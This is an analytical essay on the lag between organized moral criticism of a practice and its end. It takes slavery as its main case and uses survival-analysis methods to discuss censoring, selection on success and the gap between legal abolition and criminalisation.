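# How long moral reform takes: the time between organized criticism of a practice and its actual end

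## What counts as the lag between moral criticism and the end of a practice

Moral reform is the ending of an established practice after people come to see it as wrong. Slavery, capital punishment and the corporal punishment of children all have long records with dates. Each had critics for generations before governments acted, and a law did not always end the practice. Historians have written chronologies of the campaigns, lawyers and advocacy groups keep databases of the statutes, and survey researchers have asked people what they do at home and what they think is right.

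These records make it possible to estimate a reform lag, the number of years between a stated starting point of moral criticism and a stated end point of the practice. Both points need to be stated because the choice of dates can change the estimate by centuries. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they measure how long patients survive. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) tells cancer researchers to specify what the event is and when the period of observation starts and finishes.

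The length of the lag matters for the option value argument, which is roughly that societies should survive first and put things right later. That argument depends on surviving societies being able to correct their moral errors. History gives this some support if errors usually end within a century or two of the first organized protest. If many last far longer or never end, survival alone is a much weaker reason to expect correction.

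### Where the count starts

The earliest possible starting point is the first recorded objection. For slavery in the Greek world, that is a remark in Aristotle's *Politics*, which House Divided, a history site at Dickinson College, dates to 350 BCE. Aristotle, who went on to defend slavery, mentions unnamed thinkers who held that mastery over another person is contrary to nature and unjust because it rests on force. Tales of Times Forgotten's *Did Abolitionism Exist in Ancient Greece and Rome?* (2019) describes this passing mention as probably the closest thing to a serious attack on slavery from classical Greece.

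Some seven centuries later, Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop, preached against slaveholding in a homily on Ecclesiastes. According to *The 'Whole Humanity'* (2009), a study of that homily, no other surviving ancient text condemns slavery as fiercely. Huffmaster (2019), however, criticizes the "bombastic assertions" that scholars have based on what amounts to three paragraphs.

Gregory objected alone, and as far as anyone can now tell, so did the people Aristotle had in mind. The second possible starting point is organized critique, which is criticism by a group that meets, publishes or petitions against a practice. The third is the first mass campaign, when petitions and boycotts draw in a large public. Measured to the British emancipation act of 1833, the lag for slavery is nearly 2,200 years from Aristotle's unnamed thinkers, more than 1,400 from Gregory, and 145 from the Quaker protest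 at Germantown in 1688.

Another problem with using first objections as the starting point is that nobody knows when they happened. Hill and Sevilla spent about eight hours searching for the origins of women's rights and animal welfare, and found it very hard to establish what people in the past privately thought. Many of those who held early views on women's rights were presumably women, whose opinions were seldom written down, and Hill and Sevilla expect the same problem with slavery. The people with the strongest reasons to object to slavery were the enslaved. The first recorded objection therefore gives only the latest possible date for the first actual one. Statisticians call a duration with an unobserved beginning left-censored. Organized critique is a better starting point mainly because organizations leave records such as minutes and pamphlets.

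Several different lengths can be correct for the same reform, depending on when the count starts. In the United States, the Supreme Court ended the exclusion of same-sex couples from marriage nationally in 2015. *Betting on the Tortoise* (Foster, Solomon and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Bridgespan Group, which advises philanthropists, gives two figures for the work that led to this. It counts 22 years of disciplined work, starting from a Hawaii court ruling in 1993, and 12 years of work by an organization that existed only for that purpose. The second count starts in 2003 with the campaign group Freedom to Marry, where Solomon was national campaign director. Bridgespan's earlier *Marriage Equality* (2017) put the focused effort at "less than two decades". The law review article *Marriage Equality's Lessons* goes back to 1967, when Jack Baker proposed to Mike McConnell, who wanted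 a marriage the state would recognize. Baker enrolled in law school two years later and then sued for one. Counting from the proposal gives 48 years, four times the shortest figure.

### Where the count stops

End points vary in the same way. The earliest is the first change in law, when one state or country acts while the others carry on. In the marriage case, that was a 2003 court ruling in Massachusetts, and 37 states and the District of Columbia allowed same-sex marriage before the national ruling. Counting to the Massachusetts ruling gives a lag 12 years shorter than counting to the national one.

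A general law can legally abolish a practice or criminalise it. Legal abolition withdraws legal permission or recognition for the practice. Criminalisation makes people liable to prosecution for it, and may come much later. For example, a state that no longer recognises property in human beings will not return a runaway to a master, but unless it also has an offence of slaveholding, a prosecutor may have nothing to charge the master with.

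The last end point, and the one most critics cared about, is when the practice has actually become rare. The enforcement gap is the time between legal abolition and that point, and its likely length depends on who carries out the practice. In *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (2021), written for the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people extend moral concern, Harris notes that a ban on capital punishment clearly prevents executions if the authorities respect it, while for other reforms the link between the formal change and the benefit needs checking. The state carries out executions itself and can simply stop. But parents hit children in private, and a researcher can learn almost nothing from a statute alone about how often they do it. The year in which a practice ended also depends on the threshold chosen for "rare".

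The lag has three stages: from criticism to campaign, from campaign to law, and from law to practice. The evidence for the first comes from surviving texts, for the second from chronologies and legal databases, and for the third from surveys and counts of what people do. The average length of one stage is little help in estimating the others, and much confusion about whether reform is fast or slow comes from comparing the second stage of one reform with the full length of another. Foster and colleagues count 30 years for American women's suffrage, starting with the National American Woman Suffrage Association in 1890. It took more than 70 years by some measures mentioned in WHYY's *Protests in the long term*.

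The first stage may be the longest and is certainly the worst documented. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied the end of duelling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery, and concluded that in none of them were people "bowled over by new moral arguments" (quoted in Barnes & Noble's review of *The Honor Code*). The arguments were already familiar. According to The New York Review of Books, they had been made against all three practices for a long period without changing what anyone did. Appiah argues that change came when the practices began to threaten people's honour. Even if that explanation is wrong, the timing suggests that the appearance of a good argument is a poor guide to when a practice will end.

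The stages need not come in order. Hill and Sevilla's list for animal welfare includes a 1635 law against ploughing by the tail and pulling the wool off living sheep, passed 189 years before the 1824 founding of what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* questions the usual view that people first gain a moral insight and then change their institutions to fit it. When a law precedes the campaign, the second stage has a negative length, and a researcher has to decide whether the law was a first step in the same reform or a separate matter.

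### Practices that have not ended yet

Even when both dates are agreed, the average lag can be too low if it leaves out practices that haven't ended. Suppose a researcher follows five practices from the first organized critique of each. Three ended after 50, 100 and 150 years, and the other two are still in force after 200 and 250 years. The average of the finished cases is 100 years, but it leaves out the two practices that have lasted longest.

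Practices still in force are right-censored, meaning that their full lag is unknown because they have not yet ended. The statistics notes *Time-to-event Models* explain that dropping such cases biases the result towards the finished ones. Treating the two practices that continue as though they had ended today gives a total of 750 years over five practices, or an average of 150 years. That average is still too low, since both will last longer than they have so far.

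The standard remedy is to estimate a hazard rate, the chance per year that a practice ends, given that it has lasted until then. Rodríguez, in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function*, derives the estimate for a hazard λ that stays the same every year. A practice that ended after t years contributes λ·exp(−λt) to the likelihood, for lasting t years and then ending. A practice still in force after t years contributes only exp(−λt), for lasting at least that long. The logarithm of the product of these contributions is D·log λ − λT, where D is the number of endings and T is the total time under observation. It is largest when λ is D/T, which is therefore the estimate.

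In the example, D is 3 and T is 50 + 100 + 150 + 200 + 250 = 750 practice-years, so the hazard is 3/750, or 0.4% a year. With a constant hazard, the average duration is one divided by the hazard (Rocke 2024, *Basic Quantities and Models*). The expected lag is therefore 250 years, compared with the 100 years calculated earlier from the same five histories.

The estimate of 250 years is not very reliable because it is based on only three endings. Rodríguez gives the variance of the estimated hazard as D/T², which here means a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points on a hazard of 0.4% a year. A rough 95% interval, calculated on a logarithmic scale, runs from about 80 to about 780 years. Researchers seldom find many more endings than this for any one kind of practice unless they count each country separately, and those endings are not independent because countries copy one another.

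The other weak point is the assumption of a constant hazard. Rodríguez notes that D/T is the best estimate only if the risk does not change with age, but Appiah's cases suggest that it does, since nothing happens for a very long time and then the end comes quickly. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki's *Statistical methods in public health* recommend cutting a long follow-up into bands and estimating a separate hazard for each. For the five practices, the first hundred years contain two endings in 450 practice-years (0.44% a year), the second hundred contain one in 250 (0.40%), and the remaining fifty contain none in 50. The rate looks steady across the first two bands. At 0.4% a year, one would expect only 0.2 endings in the last 50 practice-years, so the zero is not evidence either way about whether old practices have become permanent.

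The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a more cautious method that Clark and colleagues describe, makes no assumption about the shape of the hazard. It multiplies the shares of practices that survive each ending. One practice in five ends at year 50, leaving 80%. One of the remaining four ends at year 100, leaving 60%, and one of the remaining three at year 150, leaving 40%. The surviving share falls below one half at year 150, so the median lag is 150 years. After that the curve stays flat, and the data alone do not determine an average. If the last two practices never end, there is no finite average.

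The median is therefore the safer number for historical work, and anyone who cites the 250-year figure should also state the assumption behind it. Both are better than the average of the finished cases.

### Criticisms that won

A statistician can adjust for censoring as long as the dataset includes cases in which the practice has not ended, but most failed criticisms are never included. People remember the objections that succeeded, and they date the start of the criticism by working backwards from the victory. This selection on success distorts the data in two ways.

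One source of error is the choice of starting date. According to The Monkey Cage (2019), a political science blog, popular accounts move quickly from the 1963 March on Washington to the Civil Rights and Voting Rights Acts of 1964 and 1965. A. Philip Randolph first proposed such a march in 1941, and counting from then lengthens the lag from one or two years to 23 or 24. Historians who know the outcome can also make the lag too long by searching for early critics, such as Gregory of Nyssa, who condemned slaveholding in the fourth century. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict.

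Foster and colleagues examined ten major national policy advances in the United States over the past century and found that they took about 25 years of structured work on average. Their summary, *Policy Incrementalism* (2024), gives a range of 25 to 30 years. Each interval runs from the creation of a campaigning organization to a significant federal victory. The shortest are sentencing reform (11 years) and same-sex marriage (12), and the longest are abortion restriction (48) and marijuana (52). The mean is just under 26 years and the median is between 20 and 21.

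Some of the dates make the campaigns look shorter than they were. The marijuana "victory" is a president's support for federal decriminalisation in 2022, which is not a law. The chart starts the National Rifle Association's campaign in 1977, though the organization dates from 1871. The larger problem is that all ten campaigns won. The sample includes no campaign that started in 1950 and is still going, and none that gave up. The figure therefore shows how long the organized push took in cases where it worked, and it cannot be used to predict how long a new campaign will take.

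Samples that include failures give different results. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged some part of the status quo between 1800 and 1945. Fuller notes that Gamson picked them at random from hundreds. Harris (2019) reports in *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?* that 49% won new advantages for the people they spoke for, while 42% collapsed with neither gains nor recognition. Harris adds that even this sample overstates the odds of success, because a group had to reach a certain prominence before anyone could study it. In a much rougher exercise with a similar result, a participant in the online discussion *What is a reasonable outside view for the fate of social movements?* scored a random selection from Wikipedia's list of social movements, relying partly on gut feeling, and gave 44% of them zero for effectiveness.

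Suppose we add to Bridgespan's ten successful campaigns ten imaginary ones that each worked for 26 years without success. The total years of effort double while the number of endings stays at ten, so the expected wait rises from 26 years to 52 if the chance of success is the same every year. Nobody knows how many campaigns actually failed, but Gamson's results make one failure for every success a reasonable guess. That guess may be low, because Gamson's test of success, winning "new advantages", is easier to meet than winning a federal victory.

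The lag also keeps growing after a campaign collapses, because the practice it opposed is still there. The unit to follow is therefore the practice, not the organization. A dataset that drops a practice when its critics go quiet breaks the condition that Clark and colleagues set for all these methods, which is that cases that leave observation must be as likely to reach the event later as cases that stay.

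### Measuring without settling the morals

Calling a change "reform" is a moral judgement. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, introduce a journal issue on what could justify saying that the world is morally better than it was a century ago. The essay *Whither Moral Progress?* replies sceptically that if people judged past values only by their distance from present ones, they would think values had been improving all along, even if the changes were random.

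A researcher can date the first petition against a practice, the law against it and its last recorded instance without deciding whether the practice was wrong. Harris deliberately avoids moral assessment of the movements covered in the Sentience Institute case studies. Moral judgement does, however, affect the choice of what to study. Slavery is an obvious candidate because almost everyone now condemns it, and choosing it for that reason is another form of selection on success.

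Bridgespan's list includes both sides of the abortion dispute. Legalisation took 18 years, from 1955 to *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. Restriction took 48, from 1974 to the 2022 *Dobbs* decision that overturned *Roe*. Readers will disagree about which of the two was the reform, but the length of each interval doesn't depend on the answer.

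## Historical chronologies: from Quaker protest to emancipation

Historians have enough dated documents to time each stage of the British campaign against slavery. The first organized protest took place in 1688, and forced "apprenticeship" ended 150 years later, in 1838. A committee in London began a national campaign in 1787, 99 years after the first protest. Parliament took another 46 years to abolish slavery in the colonies, in 1833, and most of the people it nominally freed had to wait 5 more years before they could leave their masters.

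### The ninety-nine years before a campaign

Four Quakers in Germantown, a settlement near Philadelphia, wrote the 1688 protest, Henderich and up de Graeff among them. The full text is in the National Park Service's *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*. The protest rests mainly on the Golden Rule. It argues that nobody wants to be sold, so nobody should buy, and that buying stolen people is no better than stealing them. The writers also asked whether slaves did not have "as much right to fight for their freedom" as their masters had to keep them enslaved. They dated the paper the 18th of the second month, which was April because the English year then began in March. Some later accounts take it to be February.

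The local monthly meeting found the matter too weighty and passed it to the quarterly meeting, which passed it to the Yearly Meeting, the highest Quaker body in the region. The Yearly Meeting decided that it would not be proper to give "a positive judgment". The paper later went missing. The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Brief Statement of the Rise and Progress of the Testimony* (1843) reports several searches for it and a fear that it no longer existed, but it survives at Haverford College. Most later campaigners had probably never read it, so the 99 years counted from it do not measure how long one argument took to travel from Germantown to London.

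Fifty-five years after Germantown, the Yearly Meeting's rules still dealt only with importing slaves and did not discourage owning them. In 1696 the meeting advised members not to encourage further imports. Quakers in the Chester district asked it to go further in 1711, 1715, 1716 and 1729. In 1716 it answered that members should avoid buying newly imported slaves, so as not to offend Friends who objected, but that "this is only caution and not censure". The subject then disappears from the minutes for over a decade. In 1730 the meeting told members to be "very cautious" about such purchases, and in 1743 it began requiring local meetings to report regularly on whether their members complied.

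Nobody in these minutes refutes the Germantown argument. Many members owned slaves, and the meeting kept pointing out that Friends in other colonies owned more. It also complained to London in 1712 about other traders, "over whom we had no gospel authority", who brought slaves in regardless. Pennsylvania passed a law putting a duty of twenty pounds on every imported slave, but the Crown annulled it.

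Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados, tried to shame his fellow Quakers in the 1730s. Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers* describes him standing barefoot in the snow outside a meeting house to show what slaves endured without proper clothes. The Quakers expelled him for publishing attacks on members who owned slaves. John Woolman, a New Jersey Quaker, was more tactful. When his employer told him to write a bill of sale for a woman in 1742, he did, but he told both seller and buyer that he thought slave-keeping inconsistent with Christianity. When he stayed with slaveholding Quakers on his travels, he embarrassed them by paying their slaves for any service. The Yearly Meeting approved his antislavery essay for publication in 1754. Mueller, in *John Woolman*, thinks Woolman's gentler approach made him more acceptable than his predecessors. That may be right,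 but Woolman also had an easier audience, after more than ten years of regular inquiries into members' conduct.

At the Yearly Meeting of 1758, Woolman warned Friends that if they kept waiting for some extraordinary means of freeing the slaves, God might answer "by terrible things in righteousness". According to Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758*, the meeting then urged members to free their slaves and appointed a committee, including Woolman, to visit them at home. Accounts differ on how far the decision went. According to PBS's *This Far by Faith*, the meeting prohibited buying and selling slaves outright. The historians David Brion Davis and Steven Mintz date that prohibition to 1774, in a passage reproduced in the American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery*. Mueller writes that the penalty in 1758 was removal from positions of authority, so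 the accounts are consistent if offenders lost their membership under the later rule.

In September 1776, the Yearly Meeting made owning slaves grounds for expulsion, telling local meetings to "testify their disunion" with anyone who still refused to free their slaves. (The Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery* dates this decision to 1775, but the minute is from 1776.) Woolman had died four years earlier. The Quakers, a small pacifist sect, thus took 88 of the 99 years to end slaveholding among their own members.

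### Why the turn came in the 1780s

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown wrote *Moral Capital* (2006) to explain why a British antislavery movement began in the late 1780s and not earlier. He starts by noting that disapproval was already common. Roman and medieval lawyers had called slavery contrary to nature, and many eighteenth-century people who learned about the slave trade were horrified by it but did nothing. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown compares them with people today who know that the meat they eat involves needless cruelty. He argues that inaction is the normal response to a recognised wrong, and that historians need to explain why some people acted.

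Part of Brown's explanation, given in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, is that the Quakers had no priesthood that could silence dissenters. They also lived in places where slavery existed but did not support the whole economy. Pennsylvania had about 6,000 slaves among 120,000 residents in 1750, according to the state's Historical and Museum Commission. Barbados, where sugar production depended on slavery, had many Quakers and a few dissenters, but the dissent soon ended.

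But the Quakers' reform of their own sect did not immediately lead to a public campaign. When American Quakers asked wealthy Quakers in London to lobby Parliament, the Londoners refused because they wanted to avoid controversy. Brown thinks the American Revolution changed this. Colonists who wanted to resist Parliament began to claim natural rights, and the Quaker pamphleteer Anthony Benezet asked about the natural rights of the people the colonists owned. British writers mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty, and Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Brown stresses that the politicians on both sides were trying to discredit each other and had no plan to free anyone. Their quarrel still mattered because blaming someone for slavery implied that somebody could have chosen otherwise. It also made opposition to slavery a mark of good character, for a person or for a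 nation.

After Britain lost the American War of Independence, its elite spent a few years asking what had gone wrong with the empire, and began to listen to people who already doubted slavery. These people had mixed motives. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, by Wyman-McCarthy, summarises Brown's examples, such as evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, wanted to make a name for himself. Brown regards him as the first person to imagine a national public movement against the slave trade, and Clarkson worked on little else until 1807.

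This account fits the dates better than one in which a new idea changes people's minds, since the idea of natural rights had existed for centuries. Appiah's cases of duelling and footbinding followed the same pattern. However, Brown has shifted slightly since writing the book and now gives more weight to two changes in the mid-eighteenth century. People increasingly ridiculed the legal theory that slaves were prisoners of a just war whose captors had spared their lives, and they gained a new respect for strong feeling. If he is right, some of the 99 years were spent improving the case against slavery.

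### Forty-six years in Parliament and five in apprenticeship

The London committee of 1787 aimed only at the slave trade. Within a few years, petitions from all over the country and a boycott of slave-grown sugar supported its campaign. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) records that the House of Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792. The Commons set 1796 as the date for ending the trade, but the House of Lords postponed the matter.

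War with France began in February 1793. Wyman-McCarthy attributes the campaign's interruption to a conservative backlash against the French Revolution, which made any popular agitation look dangerous. The trade ended in 1807 instead of 1796, so the war and the backlash delayed its end by at most about eleven years, and probably fewer, because the Lords might have kept stalling in peacetime.

The war later helped abolitionists win the Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806, which stopped British traders from supplying foreign colonies and which supporters could defend as a measure against the enemy. Anthis and Anthis conclude that when moral argument stalls, campaigners should look for a law that is easier to agree on and that shrinks the industry indirectly. The government had also changed. William Pitt, the prime minister, died in January 1806, and the new ministry included several politicians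 who had long favoured abolition. They had not come to power because of slavery, but the 1807 act was one of their few joint achievements in about a year in office.

Abolitionists spent much of the next 16 years acting on a mistaken prediction. Most of them expected slavery to decline once the planters could no longer import people. When it didn't, they suspected smuggling and asked for a register of slaves. Then they asked for better treatment of slaves, but the planters refused to cooperate in any meaningful way. Campaigners didn't found a society against slavery itself until 1823, and even then they put "mitigation and gradual abolition" in its name.

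In the decade before the 1833 emancipation act, the obstacle was Parliament. Residents of Nottingham gave up nothing by signing a petition, and Brown doubts that any issue united the British public more. But the planters had friends in the Tory governments of the 1820s and drafted many of the regulations meant to restrain them. Freeing slaves without compensating their owners also looked like confiscating property, even to MPs who had never seen a plantation. The Reform Act of 1832, which widened the franchise for unrelated reasons, brought in a Parliament much less friendly to the planters. The 1833 act paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and none to the slaves.

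Enslaved people had meanwhile been acting against slavery without any of these bodies. In Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas, they rebelled in 1791. By 1804 they had an independent state, Haiti, even though France had restored slavery in its colonies in 1802. This took 13 years, while the British campaign took 51 from the founding of its committee to freedom. Brown cautions that Saint-Domingue was exceptional. Elsewhere masters kept control by terror, and mutilation was an ordinary punishment. He finds it remarkable that people rebelled at all.

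It is hard to say how the revolts affected the British timetable. News from Saint-Domingue gave planters an argument against agitation in the 1790s, but it probably also made importing more enslaved people look risky. Wyman-McCarthy credits resistance by the enslaved and the persistence of activists for the campaign's recovery in the early nineteenth century. Enslaved people rose in Barbados in 1816, in Demerara in 1823 and in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before the emancipation act. A historian who relied only on minutes and statutes would miss the role of these revolts. The Germantown petitioners had anticipated such revolts when they asked their pacifist brethren whether they would take up the sword against slaves who rebelled.

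The act came into force on 1 August 1834. Children under six went free at once. Nearly everyone else became an "apprentice" and owed their former owner most of the working week without pay. Parliament planned to keep field workers in apprenticeship until 1840, but after further campaigning the colonial legislatures released them on 1 August 1838.

### When the last people left slavery in Pennsylvania

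Pennsylvania's assembly acted long before Parliament did. On 1 March 1780, it voted 34 to 21 to pass the first act for the gradual abolition of slavery in America, 92 years after the Germantown protest.

The act freed hardly anyone immediately. People already in slavery stayed there for life if their owners registered them by 1 November 1780. Children born to enslaved mothers after the act became servants until the age of 28, so the first of them could not claim freedom under it before March 1808. *A Just and True Return* (Young, 2022) collects 6,312 registrations from surviving county records, of which 2,347 are for children held until 28. When women serving these terms had children, owners registered those children for 28 years too, until the state supreme court ruled against the practice in 1826.

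*Active Silence, Archival Presence, and an Enslaved Mother's Legal Knowledge* (Young, 2025) describes what this meant on one estate in Washington County. In 1807 a woman called Priscilla refused to name her newborn daughter because she knew that an owner could not register a child without a name. The owner, John Hoge, invented one. In 1825, 45 years after the abolition act, his executors auctioned a 21-year-old woman and her infant daughter for eighty dollars, about what the estate had received for 25 lambs.

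Slavery in Pennsylvania has several possible end dates. The federal census counted 3,737 slaves in the state in 1790, 795 in 1810, 64 in 1840 and none in 1850. Historic Hudson Valley's *Gradual Emancipation Acts* dates complete legal abolition to 1847, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) gives the same year for the release of the last enslaved Pennsylvanians. But the census classed people only as slave or free, and Young warns that it hid people who were serving terms. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Afrolumens, a site about Pennsylvania's Black history, estimates that hundreds of them were still in bondage in 1850. It cites a boy called Saul, whose owner registered him in 1830 despite the court ruling. If he served his full term, he became free in about 1858. The site treats 3 February 1865, when Pennsylvania ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, as the official end.

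The time from the act to the end of slavery was therefore 67 or 85 years, depending on whether one counts to 1847 or 1865. If the endpoint is when slavery became rare, it could be as early as 1810, assuming the census is reliable. The delay mostly resulted from the law's own terms, because the assembly had chosen to let owners keep the people they already enslaved, though some evasion of the law also contributed.

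### The same count for the United States and Brazil

The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery across the United States in December 1865, though forced labour for debt persisted in the South. New Jersey still listed 18 "apprentices for life" in 1860, according to The Legal Genealogist's *Freedom tiptoes into Pennsylvania*. The American lag is 177 years when measured from the Germantown protest of 1688, with 87 years before the founding of the Pennsylvania Abolition Society in 1775 and 90 after. It is 32 years when measured from the founding of the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1833, which demanded immediate emancipation nationwide.

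Brazil abolished slavery on 13 May 1888. It had banned the import of slaves in 1831 but failed to enforce the ban. A law of 1871 declared the future children of enslaved women free, but let masters keep the children's labour until age 21. The Brazilian Anti-Slavery Society dates from 1880, though smaller local groups came earlier.

| Place and end date | Years from the 1688 protest | Years from an antislavery society | Years from a first abolition law |
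|---|---|---|---|
| British colonies, 1838 | 150 | 51 (from 1787) | 5 (from 1833) |
| Pennsylvania, 1847 | 159 | 72 (from 1775) | 67 (from 1780) |
| United States, 1865 | 177 | 90 (from 1775) | 85 (from 1780, one state) |
| Brazil, 1888 | 200 | 8 (from 1880) | 17 (from 1871) |

The first column is least meaningful for Brazil, where abolitionists were not responding to the lost Pennsylvania petition. Brazil's lag in the second column is short only because its national society started so late. By then, Britain had been pressing Brazil over the slave trade for decades, and the London committee had been founded 93 years earlier. A country that adopts a reform late can have a very short lag even though its people have endured the practice longer than people anywhere else.

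The American intervals are long for a different reason. Historians distinguish societies with slaves, such as Pennsylvania, from slave societies, in which the whole economic and political order depends on slavery. Brown expects societies with slaves to give up slavery more easily. British voters could abolish a practice that went on thousands of miles away, but in the United States slaveholders were voters and legislators, and it took a civil war to defeat them.

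### Would slavery have ended anyway?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that slavery might still be widespread today if a few things had gone differently. He wants to show that moral values do not improve automatically as technology advances. He relies heavily on Brown, but Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses the choices activists made in it, when values were unsettled and could have gone several ways.

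The first argument that abolition was contingent is economic. The movement against the slave trade arose when the trade was at its height, and Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable. The movement also had no precedent, since earlier objectors had usually defended a particular group, such as fellow Muslims or conquered Native Americans, and had not challenged slavery in general. Brown also maintains that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. On this view, slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without the British movement.

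The best-known opposing argument is economic. Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when its West Indian colonies became less profitable and free-market ideas took hold. Research in the 1970s disproved the claim about declining profits, though Wyman-McCarthy considers the part about free-market ideology more durable. According to a newer version, which draws on the World Values Survey, people care less about survival and tradition and more about self-expression as their countries grow richer and better educated. Brown flatly rejects this version because Rome and the European empires of the late nineteenth century were rich and used their wealth to dominate others. He is more receptive to the related idea that growing concern about harm and fairness turned people against slavery. He agrees that opposition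 to slavery was part of a wider revulsion at bloody punishments, but thinks the antislavery movement did as much to produce that revulsion as to express it. For example, opposition to flogging in the Royal Navy came partly from opposition to whipping slaves.

The argument from democracy is harder to dismiss. Britain's wider franchise of 1832 broke the planters' hold on the Commons, and many other countries widened theirs over the following century. Brown accepts that this probably weakened slavery in western Europe, though he adds that the United States was a republic and still had slavery. He also accepts that some legislative attack on slavery became far more likely once a lasting movement existed, but he considers it improbable that such a movement would start at all.

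Some of the chronology suggests that abolition did not depend entirely on London. Vermont prohibited slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania passed its act in 1780, both before the London committee met, and the rebels of Saint-Domingue did not need a British example. Brown himself thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding even without the Revolution. But these cases all come from the same few decades and the same Atlantic world, so they are weak evidence that abolition would have arisen independently elsewhere.

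Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in the Asterisk interview he declined to call abolition unlikely or highly contingent and said only that modernization would not have produced it naturally. The evidence is stronger for the weaker claim. Without the American war, the first stage could easily have lasted 130 or 150 years instead of 99, but it is much harder to show that it would never have ended.

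Wyman-McCarthy broadly accepts the contingency argument but has reservations about using abolitionism as a model for movements today. MacAskill asks why the movement arose and says less about how it won. Recent historians have found several overlapping movements, in which Black and white activists used different arguments, and Wyman-McCarthy suggests that this research might yield tactical lessons that MacAskill misses. MacAskill does conclude that reformers must be willing to promote unpopular ideas despite ridicule, and he keeps a picture of Benjamin Lay on his desk. But drawing that lesson from Lay risks selecting on success, since there were presumably other eccentrics whose congregations expelled them and whose causes went nowhere.

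The same problem limits what anyone can calculate from the dates. One ending in 150 years gives a hazard rate of about 0.67% a year, with a standard error just as large. Splitting the period at 1787 gives no endings in the first 99 years and one in the next 51, but this does not establish that organized campaigning raised the rate. Historians chose 1787 because they knew what followed, and the American Revolution could have produced both the campaign and a Parliament more willing to listen to it. Adding the United States and Brazil does not give three independent cases, because American abolitionists learned from British ones and the Royal Navy patrolled the Brazilian coast.

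## Laws against measured practice: slavery after legal abolition

The emancipation dates of 1838, 1865 and 1888 come from laws, which are a poor guide to when people stopped working under compulsion. The choice of measure matters even more for worldwide counts, which put the number of countries with slavery around 1950 at a handful, almost 100 or 138. The lowest count includes only countries where the law still recognised property in people, all of them in Arabia according to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia. The middle count is for 1945 and rests on experts' judgements of how common forced labour was in practice. *Legal slavery in 1950* (2023), from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that publishes statistics on world development, reaches 138 by counting every country without a law against owning another person.

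### The first law on paper

Gapminder's *Legal Slavery v1* gives an abolition year for each of 195 states. The idea came from a graph by the psychologist Steven Pinker, which used the 64 abolitions then listed on Wikipedia. For each country, Gapminder uses the earliest law, constitution or signed treaty against slavery or forced labour that it can find. It excludes bans that covered only the slave trade, and laws that protected a country's own people but still let them hold foreigners as slaves.

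Louis X abolished slavery in France in 1315. The revolutionary government abolished it in all French territories in 1794, Napoleon restored it in the sugar colonies in 1802, and France abolished it for the last time in 1848. Gapminder uses 1848 because it applies France's current borders, which include several former colonies. Someone interested only in the mainland could use 1315, which is 533 years earlier.

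Gapminder's staff compiled the dates in three days, call them guesstimates, and warn that they may well have misread the law in several countries. Such errors probably don't change the overall curve much, since Pinker's shorter list produces a similar one. A more serious weakness is that many of the dates record when a country signed one of three treaties, from 1926, 1930 and 1957. Colonies could not sign treaties, so a late date for a country that became independent in 1960 may reflect its late independence, even if its colonial rulers had stopped recognising slavery decades before.

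Gapminder also departs from its rule of counting countries by their laws. In 2018 it listed North Korea, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan as having legal slavery, although all three had banned forced labour, because their governments appeared to be using it and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, could not investigate freely. The 2023 version lists China in place of Uzbekistan. The motive is reasonable, but the last few points on the curve are now based on practice, unlike the rest, which are based on law. The same test would presumably have counted the Soviet Union under Stalin as well.

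### Countries with no crime of slavery

In *Antislavery in domestic legislation*, the legal scholars Schwarz and Allain tested the common claim that slavery is illegal in every country. The usual account is that this became true in 1981, when Mauritania abolished slavery by decree, but Schwarz and Allain object that this confuses legal abolition with criminalisation.

A review of the laws of the 193 UN member states extracted more than 4,000 provisions from over 700 statutes. It recorded whether each state had a provision of each kind, but not how good the provision was. As of 2020, 94 states appeared to have no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade. Of these, 45 prohibited slavery somewhere in their domestic law but attached no criminal penalty, and the other 49 did not prohibit it at all. 112 states had no criminal penalty for forced labour.

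A master in one of these 94 countries might still be charged with kidnapping or assault, and 185 states had made human trafficking a crime. But lawmakers wrote the trafficking offences mainly for recruiters and smugglers, so they fit less well when the victim was born in the master's household and has never left it.

Schwarz and Allain also found that states which had ratified the relevant treaties were no more likely than others to have passed criminal laws. Gapminder's treaty dates are therefore weak evidence of changes in domestic law, and even weaker evidence of changes in practice. One possible reason for the missing laws is that governments long believed abolition was enough. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises the powers of ownership, and many lawyers took this to require legal ownership. The Inter-American Court of Human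 Rights rejected that reading in 2016, in a case about workers on the Brazilian ranch Hacienda Brasil Verde. The belief that abolition was enough can only be part of the explanation, since the 1926 convention already called for "severe penalties".

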